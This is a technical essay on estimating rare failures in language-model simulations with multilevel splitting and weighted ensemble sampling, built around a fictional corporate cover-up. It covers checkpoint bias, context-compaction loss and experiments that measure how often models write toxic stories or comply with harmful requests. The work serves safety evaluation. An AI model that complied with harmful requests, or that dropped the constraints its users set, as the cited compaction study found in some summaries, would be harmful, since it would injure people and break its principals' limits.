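When sequence matters, the score can be the number of events on an ordered list that have happened in the right order. For example, if the company issues a wrong report before anyone knows of the fault, that is an error, not a cover-up. Jegourel and colleagues build such scores from a formal statement of the rare event, using small monitoring programs that follow each run. In a story, the monitor also has to recognise the events in the game master's prose. Keyword rules cost almost nothing but miss paraphrases, while a short model call each turn is more reliable but costs money. The score fails when the story reaches the same end through a different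 order of events. Each checkpoint must also include the monitor's position in the list, because the current state of the world may not show what happened earlier.

A language-model judge could read the transcript and the game master's memory and rate from 0 to 10 how close the company is to issuing a false report. It needs a written scale, preferably with examples, but not a list of routes to a false report, so it might detect the manager editing the data. The judge requires another model call each turn, with a long input. At 5 cents a call, it would add 2 dollars to a 40-turn run that already costs nearly 10. Its ratings are also noisy and may depend more on tone than on how likely a false report is. A heated meeting that ends with the managers choosing honesty could get a higher rating than a dull one in which they approve the false figures.

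Text embeddings take less compute. An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The level function could be the similarity between the latest events and a description of the failure, which needs only the description and one call to a small model per turn. But similarity mostly reflects the topic, so "The managers refused to falsify the report" and "The managers agreed to falsify the report" may get almost the same score.

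The model that runs the simulation computes internal representations, which are numbers, as it processes text. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the current scene involves concealment. The probe adds little computation to each turn, but it needs labelled examples, access to the model's internals, and retraining whenever the model changes. Examples of the failure are scarce. Yang and colleagues point out that two related methods, one that steers a model through its internal representations and one that learns to guide its sampling, both depend on samples in which the rare event occurred. Examples of an intermediate step, such as a proposal to hide a fault, are easier to collect. A probe would still miss the inspector's promise on any turn when no component had retrieved it from the memory bank, because the model wouldn't have processed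 that sentence.

The last candidate is a predictor trained on pilot runs to approximate the committor. It costs little per turn once trained, but the training data are expensive. Yang and colleagues note that ordinary runs contain too few examples of a rare event. A pilot round of splitting with 1,000 runs per level would produce about a hundred examples and cost up to 40,000 dollars at Concordia's prices. The predictor can also learn from runs that stop on reaching the next level, with its own estimate for the state reached as the training target. Pigeon and colleagues alternate between using the current predictor to guide splitting and training it on the resulting runs. They tested this only on two-dimensional problems, which are far simpler than a story. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) reports that a committor learned from data can give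 more precise estimates than scores chosen by hand.

A predictor is fitted only to the routes its pilot runs took, so it may give a low score to a run that takes a different route. The final estimate should use fresh runs and a predictor fixed beforehand, so that the proof of unbiasedness applies as it does with any other level function. The pilot runs can also help place the levels. Jegourel and colleagues suggest using an adaptive run to find good thresholds and then a fixed-level algorithm for the main estimate.

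### The cost of mixed entry states

When a level function ignores something important, the entry states at a level have very different chances of failure. Lagnoux and Lezaud (2016), in *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities*, give a formula for the effect on fixed splitting. If about $m$ runs reach a level and each continues as $R$ branches, the level adds

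$$\left(\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{mR}\right)c^2$$

to the relative variance of the estimate. Here $c^2$ is the relative variance of the committors of the entry states.

For the water company's entry states at level three,

$$c^2 = \frac{0.2 \times 0.46^2 + 0.8 \times 0.01^2 - 0.1^2}{0.1^2} = 3.24.$$

With 360 entry states and ten branches from each, the extra term is $(1/360 - 1/3600) \times 3.24$, or 0.0081. The ideal relative variance was 0.01, so the total is 0.0181 and the relative error rises from 10% to about 13%. Fixed effort had a slightly higher relative error, 14%, because the number of branches from each state is also random.

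More branches at level three would hardly reduce the relative error. Running a hundred from each state would take ten times as much computation in the last stage, and the error would still be nearly 13%. This is because only about 72 of the 360 entry states contain the promise, and those states lead to 92% of the false reports. The number of states with the promise varies by roughly a tenth from one repetition to the next, and later branching can't correct that variation.

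In Lagnoux and Lezaud's optimal design, every entry state at a level has the same chance of failure, which makes the extra term zero. The water company can get closer to this by counting the inspector's promise as progress. For example, the program could make five copies of a run as soon as the inspector promises, each with a fifth of the weight. At level three, it would start ten branches from each state with the promise and two from each state without it. The same kind of calculation gives a relative error just under 10% for about 18,000 partial runs, whereas the original levels would need about 26,000 to reach 10%.

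### Levels that lead down the wrong route

Mixed entry states are a bigger problem when the promising ones are very rare. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1998), in *A Large Deviations Perspective on the Efficiency of Multilevel Splitting*, studied this using large-deviations theory, which describes how the probability of a rare event shrinks and which path a system most likely takes when the event occurs. They showed that the levels must fit the most likely path to the failure. If runs usually reach an intermediate level in one kind of state, but the runs that go on to fail mostly pass through another, splitting makes most of its copies from states that are less likely to lead to failure.

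The result is apparent bias, because as the event gets rarer, the probability that a simulation misses the important states can approach one, even with many repetitions. Glasserman and colleagues tested this on two queues in series, whose exact answer they could calculate. In one case, the first queue usually grew long and then drained into the second, but the levels didn't follow that pattern. After 16 hours and about 12 billion simulated steps, one estimate was five orders of magnitude too low.

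Estimates can be wrong even when the levels follow the most likely path. In a second case the levels followed it and the estimates were much better, but at the rarest settings the 99% confidence interval was still far from the true value.

A level function can also rise too much on easy steps. Dean and Dupuis (2007) proved that the number of branches stays manageable as the event gets rarer if, roughly, no move raises the level function by more than the move's improbability warrants. If the water company's program made ten copies of a run whenever the managers had a tense conversation, and half of all runs contained one, each such level would multiply the number of runs by five.

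If a story can reach failure by several known routes, the level function can score progress along each and use the highest score. For example, a clerk at the water company might also be able to enter false figures without any vote. A given score needs to mean about the same chance of failure on both routes, or one route will get most of the copies. Bréhier and colleagues also allow extra copies of runs on an undersampled route, as long as the weights account for them.

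The choice of level function can affect the estimated duration of rare transitions as well as the estimated failure probability. *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014) reports that the effect on duration was the most striking. A researcher who wants to know how quickly cover-ups unfold should therefore check the estimate with a second level function.

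### Sudden jumps and reversals

Glasserman and colleagues assumed that a run can't skip a level, but a game master can skip several in one sentence. Counting the run as having passed all of them keeps the estimate unbiased but doesn't restore the lost precision. Suppose 5% of the water company's false reports occur when a single event statement takes a run from below level one straight to failure. Such a jump occurs in one run in 200,000. With 3,600 starting runs, about one repetition in 56 would contain one, and it would add $1/3600$, or 0.00028, to that repetition's estimate, nearly three times the true probability. The relative error would rise from 10% to nearly 40%.

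Adding levels between the existing ones wouldn't help, because the run would skip those too. But it may be possible to split inside the turn, because a character's attempt comes before the event statement that resolves it. If the attempt is "The manager opens the report file alone at night", the program can treat it as a level, save the run there and have the game master resolve it several times. If a jump comes without any warning sign, there is no place to split, and only more starting runs will help.

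Progress can also reverse, as when the managers change their minds about hiding the fault. The usual remedy is to use the highest score so far, so the run still counts as having reached level three. RESTART instead merges a run's copies again when they fall below the level where they split, which saves model calls without abandoning the run. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) describes RESTART as penalising runs that move away from the rare event.

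The highest score isn't enough when the failure depends on how the story ends. Suppose the failure is that a false report remains uncorrected at turn 40. Many runs might include a false report that is later retracted, leaving no failures among the final runs. Bréhier and Lelièvre designed a score for such cases. Until the condition (here, an uncorrected false report) first holds, the score measures the distance from it. After that, the score is the fraction of the total time that has passed, but only when the condition holds. The later levels therefore select runs in which the report is still uncorrected at turn 20, then turn 30, then turn 40.

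One test of the new score estimated the probability that a fluctuating quantity that tends to return to zero would be above a high threshold at the end of the simulation. In the longest simulations, at the highest thresholds, fewer than half of the repetitions with the simple score gave a nonzero estimate, while every repetition with the new score did. The new score reduced the variance by only about a third, so its main benefit was that a few repetitions were enough for a rough estimate.

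### Noisy judges and late revelations

A language-model judge may rate the same transcript 7 one time and 6 the next. If the program saves a run because it scored 7, then restores it and asks the judge again, the run may appear to have dropped below the level it just reached. Rating each state once and storing the rating in the checkpoint prevents this. The rating becomes part of the full state, and all branches start from the same value. Caching the judge's ratings is also safe, unlike caching the game master's replies.

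Storing the ratings keeps the estimate unbiased, but noise still reduces its precision, especially when the program uses the highest score so far. If the judge has a 2% chance per turn of wrongly placing a run at level three, about 55% of runs will get there by mistake within 40 turns. Those runs take up branches without having made progress. The program can reduce these mistakes with little extra compute by asking for a second rating only when the first would take a run past a level, and storing the lower of the two. If the errors were independent, the share of runs that reach level three by mistake would fall from 55% to about 1.6%. Errors caused by the wording of the transcript would probably recur, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

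Some facts are in the game master's memory long before any character learns them. A score based only on the transcript would miss the inspector's promise until the game master revealed it, so the level function should read the game master's memory too. Reading the memory doesn't affect the story as long as no character or component receives the score.

Other facts don't exist until the game master writes them. At turn 30 it might write that the inspector made the promise weeks ago, even though its memory contained no such promise. The promise wasn't part of the full state at turn 20, but the committor at turn 20 already includes the probability that the game master would invent it later. The program should therefore raise the score at turn 30 and leave the earlier scores unchanged. Marking turn 20 as a level afterward would select a starting state using knowledge of its future, which violates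 the conditions of the proof of unbiasedness. A designer could make the game master decide such facts at the start, but this would create a different simulation, possibly with a different probability of failure.

### The number of turns left

The same situation is more likely to lead to failure early in the story than near the end. Ignoring the inspector, suppose the company has a 0.4% chance per turn of issuing the false report once a majority has agreed. A run that reaches level three with 28 turns left then has a 10.6% chance of failing, compared with 0.4% for a run that reaches it with one turn left. A level function that ignores the number of turns left assigns both runs the same level.

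Dengler and colleagues (2025) tested whether timing information improves splitting, using a model in which four components had to fail in a particular order before a deadline. The probability of this was about 5 in 10 million. They compared an ordinary level function, which counted the events still needed, with five versions that also checked whether the model's timers allowed those events to happen in the right order. With 50,000 runs, direct sampling and ordinary splitting both gave an estimate of zero, while all five time-sensitive versions gave nonzero estimates. In another test, which gave each method 30 minutes, the best time-sensitive version produced a confidence interval one fifth as wide as that from ordinary splitting. The researchers designed the model to show the benefit of timing information, so the benefit may be smaller in other models.

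That version used the timers of individual components but not the time left before the deadline. In *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026) added the time left and stopped runs that could no longer fail before the deadline. Stopping those runs made the estimates more precise in two of their three models, a larger fault model and a pair of queues, because the time saved went into additional runs.

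The water company could use its pilot runs to estimate the chance of reaching the next level for each combination of level and turns left, and include those estimates in the score. Bréhier and Lelièvre suggest the simpler approach of raising the standard for progress over time. A proposal to hide the fault would then count for more at turn 10 than at turn 35.

Dengler and colleagues can stop late runs without bias because their software proves that the failure can no longer happen. In a story, stopping a run avoids bias only if a fixed rule makes the failure impossible, for instance if the code accepts reports only at scheduled board meetings and the last meeting has passed.

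## The bias from game-master memory missing from the checkpoint

An incomplete checkpoint can make the estimate wrong on average, while a poor level function makes it noisy. Splitting is unbiased only if a restored run has the same probabilities for its future as the saved run. Suppose the water company's checkpoint holds the transcript, turn number, grounded variables and characters' memories, but not the game master's memory bank. A run restored at level three then lacks the inspector's promise, which nothing else in the checkpoint records.

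Storing the score as well would not help. Hodgson and colleagues point out that the value of a level function over time is not in general a Markov process, so its present value alone does not determine the probabilities of its later values. For example, two runs rated 7 out of 10 may have very different chances of failure.

### The error at a single level

Write the full state of a run as $(s, m)$, where $s$ is the part that the checkpoint saves and $m$ is the part that it loses. The lost part need not be a dramatic secret. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), a study that uses Concordia, the game master's memory contains the beliefs and desires inferred for the players, and the program checks later effects against them. The error at a level depends on three things:

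- $\pi(m \mid s)$, the distribution of the lost part among unbroken runs that reached the level with the saved part $s$;
- $q(m \mid s)$, the distribution from which a restored run gets its replacement;
- $g(s, m)$, the probability that a run continued from $(s, m)$ reaches the next level.

Some $q$ always exists, because a restored game master has to start with something, such as an empty memory bank, a default value or text newly generated by a language model.

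An unbroken run with saved part $s$ reaches the next level with probability $\sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\,g(s,m)$, and a restored run does so with probability $\sum_m q(m \mid s)\,g(s,m)$. Let $\mu(s)$ be the share of entry states that have the saved part $s$. The error in this step's probability is the average difference:

$$\Delta = \sum_s \mu(s) \sum_m \big[q(m \mid s) - \pi(m \mid s)\big]\,g(s,m).$$

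Bréhier and colleagues prove that adaptive splitting is unbiased under an assumption that excludes this error. They assume that the program continues a copied run according to the true conditional distribution, given everything that happened in the run up to the point where it reached the level.

### An unbiased estimate for a different simulation

With several levels, we can define a modified simulation that replaces $m$ with a draw from $q$ whenever a run first reaches a level, and is otherwise the same as the original. In fixed effort, every run that continues past a level is a restored run, so the runs behave exactly like runs of the modified simulation. The proof of unbiasedness therefore applies to the modified simulation, and the splitting estimate equals its failure probability, $\tilde p$, on average.

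The committor gives the exact gap between $\tilde p$ and the probability $p$ that we wanted. Between restores, the modified simulation follows the original rules, so the average committor changes only when the program replaces a memory. Adding up those changes gives

$$\tilde p - p = \sum_{i=1}^{J-1} \tilde P(A_i)\;\tilde{\mathbb{E}}\big[h(s,m') - h(s,m)\big],$$

where $m$ is the memory with which a run arrives at level $i$, $m'$ is its replacement, and $h$ is the committor in the original simulation. The tildes mean that the probabilities and averages are those of the modified simulation. There is no term for the last level, since nobody restores a run that has already failed.

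The formula uses the committor because a lost memory can affect the run several steps later. If the checkpoint at level one drops a fact that matters only when the company issues its report, the fractions reaching levels two and three will look normal. Errors at different levels can also multiply. The water company simulation restores runs at three levels, so if each restore halved the probability of the next step, the estimate would be an eighth of the true value.

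More runs do not remove this bias. Suppose losing the promise reduces the last factor from 0.1 to 0.01, so $\tilde p$ is 0.00001. With 3,600 runs per level, a 95% confidence interval would extend from about 0.000006 to 0.000014. With 36,000 runs per level, it would narrow to roughly 0.0000088 to 0.0000112. The true probability, 0.0001, is far outside both intervals. A bad level function, by contrast, causes only an apparent bias, because the average over enough repetitions is still correct.

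When memory is missing from the checkpoint, the choice of levels also affects the average estimate. If the promise arises between levels two and three, a program with no level three never discards it, and its estimate is unbiased. So if two level functions still disagree after many repetitions, the cause may be something missing from the checkpoints rather than an interval that is too narrow. Agreement is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because both sets of levels may discard the same fact.

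Methods that restore only some of their runs give an estimate between those from restoring every run and restoring none. In adaptive splitting, as Bréhier and colleagues define it, the runs that survive a round continue unchanged, and the program restores only the replacements. At the water company's level three, about a tenth of the runs would still have their own memories and would fail with probability 0.1. The other nine tenths would fail with probability 0.01, which makes the last factor 0.019. Fixed splitting would give the same factor if it continued the original run as one of ten copies and restored the other nine from the checkpoint. With a hundred copies, the factor would fall to about 0.011. The average estimate would therefore depend on the number of copies, which it should not.

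### Errors in both directions

Runs restored at level three with an empty memory bank lose the promise, so each fails with probability 0.01, even those that would have failed with probability 0.46 with the promise in memory. This lowers the last factor from 0.1 to 0.01 and the estimate from 0.0001 to 0.00001, which is ten times too low.

A programmer who notices the gap might have the software redraw the fact at each restore. Suppose the programmer assumes a general rate of 2%, because about one inspector in fifty makes such a promise in other stories. The last factor becomes

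$$0.02 \times 0.46 + 0.98 \times 0.01 = 0.019,$$

and the estimate is still about five times too low. The general rate is the wrong one to use, because runs at level three are not typical. Someone in them has already proposed hiding the fault, and inspectors in ordinary stories rarely face such a proposal.

Losing a fact that helps prevent failure has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. Suppose that in half the entry states at level three, the game master's memory records that a junior engineer has already posted the real test results to the regulator. No manager knows this. With the letter, the chance of a false report is 0.01, because the regulator usually telephones in time. Without it, the chance is 0.19. The average is again 0.1, but every restored run lacks the letter and fails with probability 0.19, so the estimate is 0.00019, nearly twice the true value. The overestimate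 can be much larger. If the protective fact were present in 90% of entry states and ruled out failure completely, and if failure were certain without it, losing it would make the estimate ten times too high.

The restored runs don't show whether the error makes the failure estimate too high or too low. A checkpoint that drops the whole memory bank loses some facts whose absence raises the estimate and others whose absence lowers it. These effects may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

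### When the missing part does no harm

The error is zero in three situations.

**The lost part does not affect the future.** If $g(s,m)$ does not depend on $m$ at any level, it makes no difference which $m$ the restored run gets. An example is a running total of the simulation's cost that no component reads.

Several methods in molecular simulation depend on a condition of this kind. *A mathematical framework for exact milestoning* (2015) assumes that the present state determines the probabilities of the future, which allows the method to stop a trajectory and restart it without its history. In *Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations* (2009), Allen, Valeriani and ten Wolde contrast milestoning with forward flux sampling, a form of splitting. Forward flux sampling starts new runs from stored states that earlier runs reached. Milestoning starts them from a general distribution at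 each level and assumes that the system loses its memory between levels.

Moroni, Bolhuis and van Erp, in *Rate constants for diffusive processes by partial path sampling*, wrote the assumption as an equation. In simplified notation, for any quantity $f$ that depends on the present or future of a run and any $k$ greater than one,

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{at level } i,\ \text{coming from } i \pm k] \approx \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{at level } i,\ \text{coming from } i \pm 1].$$

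Moroni and colleagues require levels to be far enough apart that, once a run has come from the neighbouring level, where it was before that should not matter.

*Estimating full path lengths and kinetics from partial path transition interface sampling* (Vervust, Wils and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such an approximation works. The method samples short paths, each confined to the space between three neighbouring levels, and joins them statistically. The short paths still contain the positions of all the atoms, but the joining step ignores where a path was earlier. The results agreed with those from a method that follows every path back to the starting region, both for single particles moving over a series of simple energy barriers and for potassium and chloride ions drifting apart in water. In the ion simulation, the short-path method could generate 85 paths in the time the other needed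 for one.

A third test, of a small molecule leaving the protein trypsin, gave a rate lower than those in the literature. Vervust and colleagues suspect that poor starting paths and the model of the forces between atoms caused this, and they had no full-path result for comparison, so the low rate is not clear evidence of harm from lost memory. They warn that the method is at risk when a system has several competing pathways or obstacles that the level function doesn't measure, and the inspector's promise creates such a pathway.

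Wider spacing is also less likely to help in a story than with ions in water, because constant collisions erase the effects of an ion's past, while a sentence in a memory bank stays unchanged.

**The program can rebuild the lost part exactly.** If the transcript records how each manager voted, the checkpoint doesn't need a separate tally. In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, López (2026) simulated a wireless network that fails when its delay stays above a threshold for a whole grace period, and included in the state a counter of how long the delay had been too high. A program could rebuild that counter from a saved history of delays but not from the latest delay alone.

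**The program redraws the lost part from its correct conditional distribution.** If $q(m \mid s)$ equals $\pi(m \mid s)$, the averages are right even though individual runs get different memories from the ones they had. At the water company, the program would give the promise to 20% of the runs restored at level three, raising or lowering that share where the saved transcript makes a promise more or less likely.

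*A Mathematical Theory of Optimal Milestoning (with a Detour via Exact Milestoning)* (2016) states the corresponding condition for restarting from a substitute distribution at every level. Runs that start from one level's substitute distribution must arrive at the next level with that level's substitute distribution. *Computing reaction rates in bio-molecular systems using discrete macro-states* (2013) notes that using a general distribution instead lets the levels run in parallel. A researcher who starts runs from a handwritten scene in which the managers have already agreed to hide the fault gains the same speed but takes the same risk, because the hidden facts are whatever the researcher happened to include.

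In practice, the correct conditional distribution is hard to find without complete records of the runs that reached the level, and anyone who has those records can restore from them instead.

### A small discrepancy can be a large relative error

The *total-variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any set of outcomes. For the replacement memories and the true ones it is

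$$d(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m \big|q(m \mid s) - \pi(m \mid s)\big|.$$

It limits the error at one level:

$$|\Delta| \le \sum_s \mu(s)\,d(s)\,\big[g_{\max}(s) - g_{\min}(s)\big] \le \sum_s \mu(s)\,d(s),$$

where $g_{\max}(s)$ and $g_{\min}(s)$ are the highest and lowest chances of reaching the next level for any lost part that can occur with $s$. The second inequality holds because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

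For the inspector's promise, the distance is 0.2 and the two chances differ by 0.45, so the error is at most 0.09. For the engineer's letter, the distance is 0.5 and the chances differ by 0.18, so the limit is also 0.09. Both errors reach this limit because in each case a single fact is either present or absent. However, one estimate is too low by a factor of ten, while the other is too high by a factor of 1.9.

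The limit applies to the absolute error, but estimating rare failures requires a small relative error. Suppose that 1% of entry states contain a promise, and that failure is certain with a promise and has probability 0.001 without one. The true probability of the step is then $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.001$, or about 0.011. A checkpoint that drops the promise still restores the memory correctly in 99% of entry states, and the absolute error is less than 0.01. But the estimate for the step is 0.001, about one-eleventh of the true value.

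The distance must be smallest at early levels. One in ten of the water company's runs reaches level one. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% in the final probability, without knowing anything about the committor, would require a distance of no more than 0.0001 at that level, meaning that at most one restored memory in ten thousand could be wrong. Most wrong memories would cause far less error than this worst case assumes, but a researcher still can't dismiss a discrepancy just because it affects few runs.

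### Saving more of the state

The most direct fix is to add the missing state to the checkpoint. López's version of splitting stores "all simulator state required for restarting". For a game master, that includes the memory bank, the current state of every component, the grounded variables, and any observation it has written but not yet delivered.

Zhang, Jasnow and Zuckerman (2008), in *The "weighted ensemble" path sampling method is statistically exact*, proved that weighted ensemble sampling stays unbiased even when the future depends on the whole past, provided each copy inherits its parent's entire history. They tested this with a walker on a grid that prefers the neighbouring squares it has visited least, so each step depends on everywhere it has been. The walker started beside one wall, and they measured how often it reached a wall 15 squares away before touching the near one. Weighted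 ensemble gave 10.865% and ordinary simulation 10.854%, a difference within the statistical error. Copies that kept only the walker's position would have been free to retrace its steps, and the proof would not have covered them. Because an event with a probability of 11% is not rare, the test supports the method's correctness but not its efficiency.

The difficulty is knowing that the list is complete, since a variable somewhere in the code may influence the story even though nobody thinks of it as memory. Storage is not an obstacle, because the sentences from 40 turns take up very little disk space.

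### Replaying the log

A program can also rebuild the missing memory by replaying a log of the run through the software. The log must contain every reply from the language model, including replies to the game master's internal calls, and the result of every other random draw. The program then uses the recorded replies instead of making new calls, except for any calls that retrieval itself requires. With the same code and the same retrieval results, it rebuilds the memory bank that a complete checkpoint would have saved. When the replay reaches the level, the program switches to new calls.

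A transcript of what the characters said and saw is much less useful. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had language models choose a secret word while a player guessed its letters. After four turns they forked the dialogue into several branches. In the first branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the clues so far. A run passed if the model had kept the word secret before the fork, and if it then confirmed the word it revealed in the first branch and denied the other candidates.

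Four open-weight models passed in 2% to 12% of runs when given only the public dialogue, and in 82% to 98% when the prompt also included their private reasoning from earlier turns. Four add-on memory systems, which retrieve material from earlier in a conversation, passed in no more than 14% because the word had never appeared in the conversation.

The experiment discarded the models' reasoning after every turn, so those that saw only the dialogue lost nothing more at the fork. But a game master restored from a transcript would also have only the dialogue, and would have to make up a fact that the unbroken run had already settled. Larger models would not solve this. Baldelli and colleagues prove that if two secrets both fit the public dialogue, an agent whose replies depend only on that dialogue gives each reply the same probability whichever secret is true, so it can't be consistent with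 both. Saving a private note as well did help in Hangman, where the same four models passed in 76% to 100% of runs when a fixed routine rewrote the note after each turn. The note was usually fewer than 100 tokens long.

Replay could instead repeat the game master's internal calls wherever the log lacks their results. This costs money and gives new random draws, each of which depends on the story up to that turn but not on whether the run later reached the level. In the water company as described so far, this might do no harm, because the promise doesn't affect the vote. But suppose the inspector makes the promise in only 2% of runs, and those runs are about 12 times as likely as the others to reach level three because the mayor has been dropping hints. Then 20% of the runs at level three would contain the promise. Replay would redraw it with a probability of only 2%, and the last factor would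 again be 0.019.

### Summarising the log into a new memory

Another possible repair is to have a language model read the log and write a summary for the restored game master to use as its memory. Coding agents do something similar, called *context compaction*, when their input becomes too long. They replace the record of their work so far with a summary and continue from that.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined what such summaries lose. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules, stated only in the opening message, that barred them from copying the original, using the internet or wrapping the existing code. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, and by the tenth summary 1.93 were missing, even though the summary instructions explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.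 Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

The loss hardly showed in the agents' scores, because the agents could reread their own files to see what remained to be done. But the rules existed only in the material that was lost. The inspector's promise can't be recovered from elsewhere either, because no character knows it and no file records it.

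Salle and colleagues also studied 44 real coding sessions in which a user gave instructions along the way. The next summary dropped 19% of the 269 instructions. It dropped 6% of those about what to build and 37% of those about what to leave alone. These are rules for coding agents rather than facts in a story, so the figures can only illustrate the possible effect. If a summary dropped the inspector's promise 19% of the time, the water company's last factor would be 0.083, and at 37% it would be 0.067. Either error would be much smaller than the error from losing the promise every time. But a fact from early in the story would have to be kept in a summary at each of three levels. If each summary dropped it 19% of the time, all three would keep it in only 53% of cases.

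Summaries can also add claims that the record doesn't support. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 prompts for compaction and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. It proposes a filter that checks each entry in a summary against the earlier record and removes the unsupported ones. For example, a summary for the game master might state that the inspector "seems willing to cooperate" when nothing in the log supports this, which would make a false report more likely. The filter could remove that sentence, but it couldn't restore a promise that the summary left out. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect such errors from the compacted text alone.

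Summaries cause no bias if they are part of the simulation itself. If the game master replaces its memory with a summary at the end of each scene in every run, including the runs used for direct sampling, then the summary is its actual memory, so a checkpoint that contains the summary is complete. However, the estimated failure probability is then for a simulation with a more forgetful game master, and may not be the probability the researcher originally wanted.

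### Splitting only at scene boundaries

Some of the state is temporary. In the middle of a turn, the game master may have resolved one character's action but not another's, or written an observation that no character has received yet. At the end of a scene there may be no temporary state left to lose, so the program could wait until then to save a run that has reached a level.

The delay itself adds no bias. Zhang and colleagues showed that a program can split runs at occasional fixed times and keep the probabilities correct, and *Analysis and optimization of weighted ensemble sampling* (2016) proves unbiasedness for essentially any rule for copying or removing runs. In multilevel splitting, waiting amounts to updating the level function only at the ends of scenes. The program must still count runs that fail mid-scene. The estimate will usually be noisier because the program has fewer chances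 to split.

Saving checkpoints only at scene boundaries does not preserve facts that last longer than a scene. The memory bank might hold the inspector's promise across scenes, and a checkpoint without the memory bank would lose that promise even at a boundary.

If the researcher knows which fact the checkpoint can't hold, the program can avoid splitting between when the fact arises and when it has its effect. At the water company this means dropping level three, so the last step runs from level two to the false report and has a probability of 0.01. A relative error of 10% would then take about 11,700 runs for each of the three steps, or 35,100 partial runs in all. With a complete checkpoint, the original four levels would take about 27,000, because only a fifth of the entry states at level three have the promise. They would take 14,400 if all entry states were equally likely to lead to failure.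 Dropping level three therefore takes about 30% more partial runs than using a complete checkpoint. If the promise could arise at any time from the opening scene onward, there would be no safe place to split, and the program would have to use direct sampling.

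## Experiments on splitting and its rivals in language-model text generation

When a single language model continues a fixed prompt, and the model and its sampling settings stay the same, the text so far determines the probability of every next token. The text is therefore the full state, and copying it restores the run exactly. Experiments in this setting can measure how precise splitting is with different level functions, but they can't detect bias from an incomplete checkpoint, because every checkpoint is complete.

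In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimated how often language models write toxic stories or comply with harmful requests. They used weighted ensemble sampling, the relative of splitting that redistributes its runs at regular intervals. Theirs is the experiment closest to applying splitting to story generation.

### How weighted ensemble sampling works

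The method keeps a constant number $N$ of partial texts, each with a weight.

1. Start $N$ copies of the prompt, each with weight $1/N$.
2. Extend every text by a fixed number of tokens drawn from the unmodified model. The weights stay the same.
3. Sort the texts into groups by some measure of progress towards the failure.
4. Divide the $N$ places among the groups that contain any texts, with at least one place each. Liu and colleagues gave every group about the same number.
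5. Fill each group's places by drawing from its texts at random, with replacement and with chances proportional to their weights. Every copy gets an equal share of the group's total weight.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the texts are complete, then add up the weights of those that count as failures.

Suppose 12 groups share 12,000 places equally, so each gets 1,000, and all the texts still have their starting weight. In a group of ten texts, each text gets about 100 copies, each with a hundredth of the starting weight. In a group of 9,000 texts, most texts disappear, and each remaining copy has nine times the starting weight.

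The estimate is unbiased because regrouping preserves each text's weight on average. A text with weight $w$, in a group with total weight $W$ and $n$ places, gets $nw/W$ copies on average. Each copy has weight $W/n$, so their total weight averages $w$. The rest of the proof is the same as for fixed effort. This holds for any grouping, even a random one, and any division of places among the groups, as long as both depend only on what has happened so far.

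The grouping does affect the variance, which Liu and colleagues show is about $\sigma^2/N$ for large $N$, where

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_0^2 + \sum_k \sum_b \frac{\pi_{k,b}^2}{\alpha_{k,b}} H_{k,b}.$$

The first term comes from the text before any grouping. Each group $b$ at each later pause $k$ adds a term, where $\pi$ is the probability that an ordinary text falls into the group, $\alpha$ is the group's share of the places, and $H$ is the variance of the committors that texts from the group will have at the next pause. A group adds a lot of noise if many ordinary texts fall into it but it gets few places, and its texts have very different or uncertain prospects.

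The best share of places for a group is proportional to $\pi\sqrt{H}$. At the water company's level three, $\sqrt{H}$ is about 0.5 for runs with the inspector's promise and 0.1 for runs without it, so a run with the promise should get about five times as many continuations as a run without it. This matches the earlier suggestion of ten branches for a run with the promise and two for a run without it.

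In practice nobody knows $H$, so Liu and colleagues gave each group an equal share of the places. With more groups, each gets fewer places, so doubling the number of groups reduces the variance at a pause only if it cuts the sum of $\pi^2 H$ by more than half.

### Toxic children's stories

The main experiment used TinyStories-33M, a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. The model continued each of four openings for 20 tokens, and the program regrouped the texts every 4 tokens. A separate classifier scored the finished texts for toxicity, and a score at or above a threshold counted as a failure.

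In one opening, a girl finds an old cabinet and tries to open it. Direct sampling with 1,048,576 texts gave a reference probability of 1.24 in 100,000. Liu and colleagues then estimated it using 14,336 texts for each of 40 random seeds. The figures below are per 100,000, and those for direct sampling with 14,336 texts follow from the reference probability. The *gain* is the variance of direct sampling divided by the variance of the method, for the same number of texts.

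| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that gave zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 1 |
| Random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91% | 0.18 |
| Event score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 6% | 0.38 |
| Internal representations, then event score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 3% | 2.16 |

The event score is the classifier's toxicity rating of the partial text. Runs that grouped texts by this score alone nearly always found failures, but their estimates varied more than those from direct sampling. Early in a text, the score gives little information about the ending. For example, a story about a stubborn donkey, generated from a different opening, scored −1.2, −4.1, 0.7 and 6.3 after 4, 8, 12 and 16 tokens, and ended at 9.3, above the threshold of 7. Judged by score alone, this text would have looked less promising after 8 tokens than after 4.

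The best method in the table therefore grouped texts by event score only from the eighth token. Before that, it averaged the model's last-layer representations over all the tokens generated so far and used a standard clustering method to sort similar texts into 12 groups. This needed no extra training. These representations apparently distinguished texts that were more likely to lead to the event from those that were less likely to, before the classifier could.

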